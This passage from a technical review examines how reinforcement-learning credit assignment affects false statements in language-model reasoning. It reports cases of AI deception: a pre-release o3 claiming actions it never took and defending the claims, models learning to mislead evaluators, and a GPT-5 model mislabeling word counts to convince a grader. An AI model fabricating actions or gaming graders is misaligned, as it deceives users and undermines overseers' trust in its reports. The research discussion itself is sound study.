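Li and colleagues are more concerned with the opposite error. If a grader gives a low score to any response with an unfaithful statement, the update also makes the other 97 percent of the tokens less likely. They propose a method that assigns credit to individual tokens, but they also tested ordinary GRPO with a reward of 1 for a response without unfaithful statements and 0 for any other. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of fully faithful responses from 34.6 to 90.2 percent on the financial questions, and from 40.4 to 89.8 percent on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks in which the model works from supplied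 documents.

So GRPO can remove most unfaithful statements with a single score per response, as long as the score depends on them. The penalties on faithful tokens largely average out, as expected if tokens that don't affect the score get zero push on average. This suggests that false statements survive training more because the grader's score doesn't depend on them than because every token gets equal credit.

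Along with this improvement, the model partly learned to say less. On the financial questions, its new responses scored only 39.1 percent on a measure of how much of the original model's information they preserved. The tests of faithfulness also used the same kind of automatic evaluator as the reward, so some of the gain may be specific to that evaluator.

### Faithful answers and unfaithful reasoning

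Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, counted unfaithful statements before and after training with an outcome reward. They studied small reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The questions came with a source text, and another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether that text supported the answer and each sentence of the reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it gave faithful answers 67.4 percent of the time, but only 6 percent of its chains of reasoning were faithful throughout. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 92.0 and 28.4 percent.

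The gap looks enormous partly because one unfaithful sentence makes the whole chain count as unfaithful. When the 1.5B model answered correctly, 21 percent of its sentences were unfaithful. If each sentence independently had that chance of being unfaithful, a twelve-sentence chain would be entirely faithful only about 6 percent of the time ($0.79^{12} \approx 0.06$).

Some of the bad sentences also had little to do with the answer. To find the sentences that mattered most, Nie and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and measured how much less predictable the answer became. They then used the same method to trace backward from each important sentence to the one it depended on. Counting only the sentences on this path, 39.1 percent of the 1.5B model's chains and 52.9 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's were entirely faithful. These rates are still well below those for the answers, so a grader that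 checks only the answer misses many false statements that bear on it.

As in Xie and colleagues' audit, false statements were less common where the answer was right.

| Unfaithful sentences in the reasoning | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 19.7% |

These figures also mix easy and hard questions. Still, they give no sign that unfaithful reasoning helps these models to reach correct answers.

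Nie and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on 8,000 questions from two other collections, rewarding only correct answers. As training continued, the 1.5B model's answers to NewsQA questions became more faithful, but a smaller share of its reasoning chains was faithful throughout. The researchers conclude that the reward reinforced unfaithful reasoning whenever the answer was correct, and they propose rewarding faithful steps separately.

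Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the suspected effect during training. But longer reasoning could produce the same curve. If the chains in the example above grew from 12 to 24 sentences, the share without an unfaithful sentence would fall from 6 percent to less than half a percent, even if each sentence was no more likely to be unfaithful. GRPO used about 1,027 tokens per sample during training, three times as many as Nie and colleagues' own method. Ruling out this explanation would require plotting the share of unfaithful *sentences*.

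The 1.5B model's run has a more basic problem, which shows up in the averages over the study's five question sets. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalizes extra ones.

| Model | Faithful answers before GRPO | After | Accuracy before GRPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 44.9 | 38.7 |
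| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 60.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The 1.5B model's accuracy fell, although it was rewarded for correct answers. Even on HotpotQA, one of the two datasets that supplied the training questions, it fell from 49.2 to 43.8. Perhaps the answers only became wordier, which lowers F1. But if correct answers became rarer, we can't learn much from this run about what happens when rewarding correct answers does make them more common.

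The results were different for the other two models. Qwen3-1.7B's faithfulness fell by 8.3 points, while its accuracy barely changed. That fall is about five times the standard deviation over five runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. Qwen3-0.6B's faithfulness changed by less than the standard deviation. All three models ended up between 77 and 82 percent faithfulness, despite starting at different levels. This reward may move models toward a certain level of faithfulness, raising it in those that start lower and reducing it in those that start higher, but with three models this is only a guess.

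Nie and colleagues also tested whether an unfaithful sentence does harm when the answer is correct. They gave such reasoning to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write new questions about the same article that would trigger the same confusion. The 1.5B model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5 percent of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8 percent. However, they told GPT-5.2 to make the questions as misleading as possible, and kept the one of every five candidates that produced the most errors. Without similar questions built on faithful sentences, we can't tell how much of the failure came from the original mistake.

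After GRPO, the share of faithful answers to these questions rose from 40.5 to 52.9 percent for the 1.5B model and from 52.3 to 62.2 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Part of this improvement was to be expected, since questions chosen because one model did worst on them will usually look easier for any other model. But the improvement doesn't support the view that rewarding correct answers entrenched the confusions behind them.

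### Do reasoning models make more false statements?

If outcome rewards multiply false statements, models trained heavily with them should do worse on tests of factual accuracy. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones on three such tests. TruthfulQA (in English) and HalluQA (in Chinese) consist of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version of HaluEval they used, the model has to choose the correct answer from two options. Li and Ng conclude that training with reinforcement learning or on long chains of reasoning makes models hallucinate dramatically more.

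The detailed results show the percentage of truthful or correct responses. Each cell gives the ordinary model's percentage before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
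| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests. But o1, OpenAI's first major reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three, though that comparison is not one of the six pairs. The largest losses occurred in models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, which appear in four of the six pairs. No reward acted on these models directly, so their results can't show what equal credit does, although they may have inherited some habits from DeepSeek-R1.

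Some of the scores are also too low to measure only factual knowledge. Guessing at random between two answers is right half the time, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right only 11.6 percent of the time. A model that scores this low is probably failing to give usable answers or consistently misunderstanding the task.

Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 didn't. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. They suggest that outcome rewards may be to blame and offer three theoretical reasons, none of which quite explains why false statements should increase:

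- When correct answers are rare, updates are erratic. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is small for small $p$, but it is about $1/p$ times the square of the average update. Erratic updates can push a model either way.
- To find rare correct answers, a model has to keep sampling widely, and wide sampling produces more falsehoods. But training often does the reverse. Park and colleagues' models, for instance, became more predictable.
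- A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This explains how an error can persist, but the error has to become common in some other way first.

Nie and colleagues also made a better-controlled comparison by testing one of the imitation models before and after training it with GRPO. The 1.5B model's HaluEval score rose from 45.9 to 50.9 percent, while its TruthfulQA score fell from 34.6 to 33.3 percent. Rewarding correct answers did not cause losses nearly as large as those in the table above.

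All twelve models in Li and Ng's comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are no guide to current reasoning models.

In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported a different sort of false statement in a pre-release version of o3, part of OpenAI's next generation of reasoning models. The model often claimed to have taken actions to fulfill a request when it had not. For example, it said it had run code on a laptop, although it had no access to one. It defended such claims when users questioned them.

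Transluce presented its explanations as hypotheses. Rewards for correct answers may encourage a model to guess confidently, or to act as if it had a code tool because this helps on some training tasks. The model may also make up a plausible account when a user asks how it got an answer, because it can no longer see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI says that it trained the o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which is compatible with the first hypothesis but does not specify what the rewards depended on. If a grader gave higher scores to answers in which the model claimed to have checked its results, the invented actions would resemble the invented survey in the previous section more than the ignored date. Transluce studied a finished model, and telling these possibilities apart would require access to its training and graders.

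### The case that outcome rewards improve reasoning

A theorem by Wen and colleagues predicts that training with GRPO on outcome rewards will make correct reasoning more common if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. They also tested this, and their results are the best evidence against the idea that outcome rewards multiply errors.

They were responding to an apparent failure of reinforcement learning. Researchers often measure a model's ability by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled solutions has the correct answer. Training usually improves Pass@1. But for large $K$, the original model tends to catch up and sometimes does better, and some researchers concluded that training only helps a model to find solutions that it could already produce. Wen and colleagues object that the original model often gets the answer right through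 faulty reasoning. They therefore count a solution as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions pass this test, their measure is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $K$ solutions drawn from the $G$ all fail. Pass@K has the same form, with the number of correct answers in place of $D$. Suppose four of eight solutions have the correct answer but only one of those four is sound. Then Pass@2 is 0.79 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.25.

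Qwen2.5-32B caught up on Pass@K, as $K$ grew, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on mathematics problems with an outcome reward. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every $K$ up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because those problems appeared too late to be in the original model's training data. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets. There was none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

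CoT-Pass@K rises when a model gives more correct answers, even if the same proportion of them rests on faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked a more relevant measure, the share of *correct answers* that had correct reasoning. This share rose steadily from the start, on both easy and hard training questions, although the reward never depended on the reasoning.

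It did so slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning. This is expected because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. On hard questions, the rate of correct answers rose faster than the rate of correct reasoning.

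Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be both accurate and complete, so some of the improvement may come from fewer skipped steps rather than fewer false statements.

Xie and colleagues' audit allows a rough check of the theorem's main assumption. Of the 212 solutions without a wrong step, 92 percent had the correct answer, compared with 25 percent of the 785 solutions with at least one. Putting these numbers into Wen and colleagues' formulas gives an average advantage of about +1.1 for solutions without a wrong step and −0.3 for the rest. The true gap on individual problems is probably smaller, because part of this gap arises from some problems being harder than others, but even a much smaller gap would favor solutions without a wrong step.

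Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. Earlier training may have given a model a false idea that happens to lead to correct answers, and the reward would then reinforce the idea.

**When the reasoning doesn't matter.** The assumption also fails if a model's answer doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how often this happens. They cut a chain of reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and measured $p_k$, the probability that the model would then give the same final answer. Their measure of causal importance is

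$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzles and other tasks, with rewards based on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18 of them. They also measured whether a second model would reach the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. This measure got worse on 17 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning gained about as much accuracy.

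Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning was true, but their results matter for the theorem. If the answer to a question doesn't depend on the reasoning, reasoning with a false statement is as likely to end in a correct answer as reasoning without one. The false statements then have no effect on the reward, like the date that the grader ignores, so the reward gives correct reasoning no advantage.

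Reasoning with a low CIR can still be useful, since the first few sentences might determine the answer and the rest might only check it. Even then, a false statement in the later part would have little effect on the reward.

This may reconcile some of the conflicting results. A model is unlikely to guess the answer to a competition problem, so faulty reasoning makes it less likely to earn the reward, and Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve. On NewsQA, the model can often copy the answer from the article. If its reasoning contributes little to the answer, the reward would do little to keep that reasoning faithful, and longer chains could then explain the decline that Nie and colleagues saw. Nobody has tested this by measuring causal importance and faithfulness in the same training run.

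### What the comparisons can isolate

Comparing a model before and after training measures the combined effect of several possible causes. If a program checks only the final answer, it can't reward a falsehood in the reasoning for being convincing. False statements there may still become more common by chance, because they occurred in the same solutions as something useful, because they helped the model reach correct answers, or because the reasoning got longer. If people or reward models judge the whole response, their preference for certain falsehoods is another possible cause.

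Repeating the training would help show whether a change is due to chance, because chance should push results up in some runs and down in others. If Nie and colleagues' five runs were separate training runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for Qwen3-1.7B's decline. A control run with random rewards would show how the algorithm affects false statements when the reward contains no information.

Researchers could test whether a false statement contributes to the reward or only appears alongside it by applying the swap test in the middle of a solution and letting the model finish from each version.

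The judges' errors make these figures uncertain. Suppose Xie and colleagues' step judge wrongly rejected 10 percent of right steps and accepted 10 percent of wrong ones. It would then mark at least one step wrong in about 41 percent of flawless five-step solutions, and the true share of wrong steps in solutions that reached the correct answer would be about 10 percent instead of 18.2 percent. Xie and colleagues found 89 percent agreement between a judge and human annotators, but that judge assigned rewards in their training method and had a different task. The step judge was also given the correct answer, which may have made it more lenient toward solutions that reached it.

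Li and colleagues had people check 90 samples of their evaluator's work. The evaluator caught 92 percent of the unfaithful claims, but about one in five of the claims it flagged was supported. Nie and colleagues' judge was given each sentence with the source text but without the surrounding sentences, so it may have marked a sentence as unfaithful when the model was only raising a possibility that it then rejected. Wen and colleagues' judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, assessed each solution several times, and the trained model remained ahead even when a solution needed a favorable assessment every time. Repeating the assessment reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

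A constant error rate in the judge would distort the size of a change more than its direction. It is worse if training changes the error rate by altering how the text reads. In the study of models that learned to mislead human evaluators, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, and automatic judges could become more lenient in the same way. To detect this, researchers would need human labels for samples from both before and after training, so they could estimate the judge's error rate separately for each.

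## Can credit reach the right tokens without checking each claim?

Checking every statement in every response takes a lot of computation, and the judges that do it make mistakes. Several methods avoid these checks by changing only where the reward goes. Some divide a single score among the tokens of a response, so that the explanation of the Eiffel Tower's growth gets more of it than the opening year does. Others keep several rewards separate and apply each mainly to the tokens it concerns. None of these methods can detect that 1899 is the wrong year, so they help against a false date only if it already affects some grader's score.

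### What a perfect critic would reward

The change in a PPO critic's prediction at a token estimates how much that token contributed. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a perfect critic's prediction $V$ is the probability that the model will succeed from this point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, use Bayes' rule to show how one more token changes it:

$$\log\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{1-V_{\text{after}}}-\log\frac{V_{\text{before}}}{1-V_{\text{before}}}=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{text so far, success})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{text so far, failure})}$$

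Among responses that begin with the same text, a token gets positive credit if it is more common in the successful ones than in the failed ones. When the grader ignores the date, the model writes 1899 in 30 percent of both groups, so the ratio of the two frequencies is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the date gets no credit.

Equal credit has the same effect on average, but it allows random drift. Setting PPO's $\lambda$ to 0 credits each token only for how much it changes the critic's prediction. A perfect critic would then end the drift, because every update to the date would be zero.

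Even a perfect critic would not end hitchhiking. In the earlier example, detailed answers succeeded 80 percent of the time and brief ones 40 percent, so the critic's prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the model starts a detailed answer. The opening words correctly receive the 0.2 as credit because they make success more likely. Wrong dates still become more common as detailed answers do, even though no date receives any credit.

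A perfect critic would also reward a false date that makes a right explanation more likely. When the false date, 1899, led to a right explanation 60 percent of the time and the true date, 1889, only 50 percent, the average was 53 percent. The critic's prediction should therefore rise by 7 percentage points at the false date and fall by 3 at the true one.

### How well real critics locate mistakes

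Real critics are much worse than this. Developers usually train one by using a finished response's final reward as the target at every position. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and ends with the right answer, the target is 1 before, during and after the mistake. The critic has to learn from many other responses that the mistake made a right answer less likely. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the critic must also infer, from the partial text alone, what the right answer is and what this particular model is likely to write next.

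Wang and colleagues compared a PPO critic's predictions with the success rates of newly sampled continuations. In one response, the model correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then falsely claimed that the only solution is $x=0$, although the sine is also zero at every other multiple of π. From the point before the false claim to the point after it, the sampled success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over many such pairs of points, the critic predicted the direction of the change about as well as random guessing would, with an accuracy of 50.34 percent at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last.

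TPPO's critic outputs an increment at each position instead of a separate prediction, then converts the sum of the increments so far into a probability, as the formula above suggests. With the policy held fixed, this critic got the direction right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Yet training with TPPO raised overall mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO for two Qwen3 models.

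It's surprising that a critic so close to chance helped this much. Perhaps it got better at estimating how likely the whole response was to succeed, which would make every multiplier less noisy even if the critic couldn't find the mistake. In any case, better scores after training are weak evidence that credit reached the right tokens.

*In-Context Value Learning*, the method of Manvi and colleagues, gives the critic several other responses to the same question and their rewards, along with the partial response. GRPO already samples such a group. The critic can then recognize, for example, that other responses with the same wrong step all failed. In one example from Manvi and colleagues, the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, and the critic penalizes the mistake and rewards the correction.

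The critic must not see the rest of the response it is evaluating, or that response's reward. If it did, it would predict the reward exactly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. When Manvi and colleagues gave the critic this information, its training error fell to zero and its estimates became useless. When they gave it only the other responses, its accuracy improved as they added more, and the policy improved faster.

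This is probably the most promising kind of critic for mistakes that cause failure. But if 1899 appears equally often in successful and failed responses, more responses will only confirm that the date doesn't affect the grade.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that methods like GRPO are popular because an accurate critic for a large language model is hard and expensive to train. It too proposes a stronger critic instead of doing without one.

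### Sampling continuations instead of predicting them

A developer can also measure the chance of success directly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replace the critic with fresh samples. They stop at the boundary between two reasoning steps, have the model write $K$ new continuations from that point, and average the rewards:

$$\hat V(\text{text so far})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A(\text{step})=\hat V(\text{text after step})-\hat V(\text{text before step})$$

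VinePPO's estimate needs no training and is right on average. The swap test requires the same kind of measurement for a claim early in an answer, but it compares two versions of the claim, while VinePPO compares the text with and without a step.

VinePPO outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and matched PPO's results in as little as a third of the computing time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps don't change the chance of success. Giving every token equal credit therefore seems wasteful, because it strongly adjusts the probabilities of many tokens that made no difference.

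The extra compute goes to sampling. Nine continuations from each of 20 steps add 180 partial responses for each original response. A few continuations per step also give only a rough estimate. If the success rate is near one half, the difference between two averages of eight continuations has a standard error of 0.25. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 200 continuations from each point.

*ProbePO* (2026) reduces computation by sampling only at a few selected points. For one mathematics response, sampling eight continuations per point gave the three segments advantages of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. With 32 continuations, the advantages were +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53. The signs stayed the same, but the middle segment's penalty shrank by about three quarters.

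Even so, sampling is the standard for judging other estimates. Zhang argues that the outputs of critics and automatic judges are only proxies for credit until someone compares them with real continuations, as Wang and colleagues did with PPO's critic.

### Dividing up a reward model's score

The next three methods divide a reward model's single score among the tokens, using either the model's internal workings or how its score changes when the text is altered.

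Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced Attention Based Credit, or ABC. A language model uses attention weights to determine how much each earlier token contributes to its current calculation. ABC takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the moment it computes the score, scales them to add up to 1, and gives token $t$ the reward

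$$r_t=\alpha_t\,R$$

where $\alpha_t$ is its weight and $R$ is the score. The reward model calculates these weights anyway, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55 with ABC and 5.78 when the whole score came at the end, and an automatic evaluator preferred the ABC model's answers 69 percent of the time. But dividing the score equally among the tokens gave 6.44. Most of the gain in reward therefore came from spreading the score across the answer, which makes the critic easier to train, rather than from giving more of it to the tokens that mattered.

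ABC has a more serious problem with false claims. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of a response therefore get the same treatment. A reward model that detects the wrong date may even give it a lot of attention. If the rest of the answer is good enough for a positive score, ABC then gives the date a large share of the reward.

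Methods of this kind can also use the sign of a token's effect on the score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes an alternative that adds reward to tokens that raised the score and takes some away from tokens that lowered it.

**RED** produces signed rewards in a simpler way. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, score the response after every token and credit each token with the change:

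$$r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $R(x,y_{\le t})$ is the reward model's score for the prompt and the response up to token $t$. The differences add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. Like ABC, the method adds very little computation, because the reward model already processes every token and only its last layer has to run more often.

The RED paper uses the example question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The answer, which starts with "Yes", scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the largest share. Historians usually credit the animator Ub Iwerks as a co-creator, so a careful answer would be more qualified. But RED assigns credit based only on how much each token changes the reward model's score, and "Yes" raised it the most.

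In a question-answering task, a LLaMA model trained with PPO and RED beat the same model before reinforcement learning in 59.5 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. With ordinary PPO, it won 33.5 percent. For Qwen2.5, adding RED raised the win rate only from 28.5 to 33.5 percent, and the loss rate also rose, from 22.0 to 28.5 percent. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in these tests.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the tokens' rewards, adjusting the last one to keep the total unchanged, and RED still did better than ordinary PPO. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on crediting the right tokens. Reward models learn from complete answers, so the score for half a sentence may be unreliable, and a word that merely completes the sentence could get credit for everything before it.

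**S2T-RLHF** divides the score in two stages, first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. To see how much a sentence matters, Chen and colleagues replace it with several alternatives and measure how the reward model's score changes. From these changes they estimate an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence, which gives the direction in meaning that the score is sensitive to. A calculation borrowed from bargaining theory turns the vectors into positive numbers $u_i$. Sentence $i$ and its tokens then get

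$$R_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R,\qquad r_{i,t}=c_{i,t}\,R_i$$

where a small network supplies the token weights $c_{i,t}$, which are positive and add up to 1 within the sentence.

Replacing sentences slows training. Each step took 21.2 seconds, 81.5 percent longer than in ordinary RLHF, while ABC made steps 13.5 percent longer. But GPT-4o-mini preferred answers from the model trained with sentence replacement to those from the ordinary RLHF model in about 53 percent of comparisons, and preferred the RLHF model's in 36.5 percent. Against ABC, the figures were 51.5 and 38.0 percent.

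Chen and colleagues mainly argue that credit can be too fine-grained. Raters judge claims and sentences, so a single token's share of their judgment is mostly guesswork, and training on guesses adds noise. In a single illustrative run with a high learning rate, models trained with ABC and another token-level method kept drifting from the starting model while their reward fell below zero, but S2T-RLHF remained stable. Across three random seeds, token-only credit also led to the largest drift late in training.

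S2T-RLHF has the same problem with signs as ABC. Its shares are always positive, even though it measures the information needed to avoid the problem: if replacing a sentence raises the score, the sentence was probably bad. Suppose the sentences' influence vectors are at right angles to each other. The bargaining condition then makes each sentence's share proportional to the length of its vector, which doesn't depend on whether the sentence raised or lowered the score. A sentence that lowered the score because of a wrong date could therefore receive a large share of the credit for an otherwise good answer.

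### The Eiffel Tower answer under RED

RED shows most clearly what dividing up a score can achieve, because its credits can be negative. The made-up scores below are from three different reward models for the answer "Iron expands with heat, so the tower grows in summer. It opened in 1899."

| Text so far | Ignores dates | Notices the wrong year | Likes exact years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
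| With the explanation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With "It opened in" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With "1899" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Credit for "1899"** | **0** | **−0.3** | **+0.1** |

If the reward model ignores dates, the explanation gets all of the 0.7 and the false date gets nothing, whereas equal credit would have accidentally rewarded the date too. But the correct year, 1889, would also have received nothing, so the reward still doesn't favor it over the false one.

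Finer credit is most useful with the reward model that detects the error. Suppose answers to this question score 0.4 on average. This answer scores 0.5, so equal credit makes every token in it more likely, including the wrong date. RED gives the wrong date −0.3 right away. Equal credit would also make the wrong date less likely eventually, since answers with 1889 score higher on average, but only after many noisy updates.

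The third reward model gives higher scores to answers with exact years, whether or not the years are true. RED rewards the token "1899" because it raised the score. It would also reward the invented survey, or anything else that raises a grader's score for the wrong reason. Under equal credit, noise from the rest of the answer would at least have slowed this reinforcement.

Dividing a response's score among its tokens doesn't change which answers score best, because the total stays the same apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. If two answers differ only in the year and had equal scores before, they have equal totals afterwards. Both ABC and RED come with arguments that the best possible policy therefore stays the same. Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee that their methods do no harm, but it also means the methods can't correct anything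 the reward model missed.

A better optimizer can make a flawed reward more dangerous. Chan and colleagues mention the risk that ABC makes a model exploit its reward model more, though they saw no sign of this. Li and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they trained LLaMA using REINFORCE with a baseline and a reward that combined a helpfulness score with a penalty for harmful content. Adding RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44 to 37 percent. With PPO, adding RED made the same model's answers safer, so it's hard to say how general the drop in safety is.

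RED removes accidental credit more reliably from a false claim that follows the good content than from one that precedes it. RED sets each token's reward, but PPO's multiplier for a token also includes rewards that arrive later. In "The tower, which opened in 1899, grows because iron expands with heat", the date's own reward is zero, but the explanation's reward comes after it. With $\lambda = 1$, all of that reward counts toward the date's multiplier, minus the reward the critic predicted. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward that arrives 20 tokens later still counts for 36 percent of its value.

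The experiments with these methods measured rewards, accuracy on problems with known answers, and the preferences of other models, but none of them counted false claims.

### Separate rewards for separate tokens

A single score mixes different judgments before any method divides it among tokens. Developers often start with several scores, such as one for whether a database query runs and another for whether it returns the right result. Ordinary GRPO adds these scores, then computes a group-relative advantage from the total. GDPO, a more recent method, computes a group-relative advantage for each score and then adds the advantages, but every token still gets the same sum.

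*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, which gives each reward's advantage mainly to the tokens that reward depends on. The method relies on an automatic grader having information to check the response against, such as a reference answer, an error message or one of the user's instructions.

The method takes a finished response and runs it through the model twice. The first time, the prompt includes the information behind all the rewards. The second time, it leaves out the information behind reward $k$. At each position, MRTPO measures how far apart the model's two sets of next-token probabilities are. This distance, $q_{k,t}$, is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight of token $t$ for reward $k$ is

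$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average distance over the response and $\beta$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The token's advantage is the sum over all rewards of $w_{k,t}A_k$, where $A_k$ is the response's advantage for reward $k$.

In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, a query refers to a table as "telefone", but the table's name is "phone". Leaving out the error message changes the model's predictions mostly at the word "telefone", so most of the penalty goes there.

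Suppose now that the Eiffel Tower answer has 20 tokens, two of which make up the date. One reward covers the explanation, with an advantage of +1, and another covers the date, with an advantage of −1. For the date reward, assume that the distance is 5.5 times the average at the date tokens and half the average elsewhere. For the explanation reward, assume it is a tenth of the average at the date tokens and 1.1 times the average elsewhere. Leaving aside a final rescaling, and a cap for cases where several rewards concentrate on the same tokens, the advantages are:

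| Tokens | From the explanation reward | From the date reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, with equal credit | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The 2 date tokens, with MRTPO | +0.55 | −3.25 | −2.70 |
| The other 18, with MRTPO | +1.05 | −0.75 | +0.30 |

With equal credit, the praise and the penalty cancel, so the model learns nothing from this answer. MRTPO makes the explanation more likely and the wrong date much less likely.

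Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

- **Database queries**, with three rewards. Average accuracy was 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points higher than with GDPO for the two models.
- **Following instructions**, with five to thirteen rewards per prompt. On a benchmark with kinds of instructions that did not occur in training, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points. Results varied by about 1.5 to 2.6 points between runs.
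- **Calling software tools**, with two rewards. The final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but after ten training steps one model used the required format 97 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for GDPO.

A training step took 10 to 20 percent longer.

Unlike RED's noise test, one control run by Zhai and colleagues shows that the placement of credit matters. They kept the token weights for each response but shuffled them among its tokens. For the larger query model, this lowered average accuracy from 73.2 to 71.0 percent, slightly below GDPO's 71.6. They also looked at instructions to end a response with a given phrase, where it's clear which tokens the grader checks. That phrase made up about 4 percent of the tokens and accounted for about 40 percent of the distance.

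That is still far from perfect, since most of the weight goes elsewhere. The weights also have no sign. If an answer gives two dates and the whole answer is penalized because one is wrong, the grader's information may affect the model's predictions at both dates, and the correct date then gets much of the penalty.

The larger limit is that MRTPO only determines which tokens a grader's verdict affects. The verdict itself has to come from elsewhere, and in the example the date reward came from a grader that knew the tower opened in 1889. Zhai and colleagues also note that rewards must come with information that can be written as text, and that a more efficient method makes badly specified rewards easier to optimize too.

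### A report with its own reward

OpenAI has tested a stricter separation, in which the model writes a second text whose reward depends only on honesty. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user. A further message then asks it for a *confession*, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

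Because of this separation, an honest admission raises the confession's reward without changing the answer's reward. If admitting a violation lowered the answer's reward, training would teach the model to deny it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence to convince the grader. It labeled its 11-word opening line as having 12 words. In the confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

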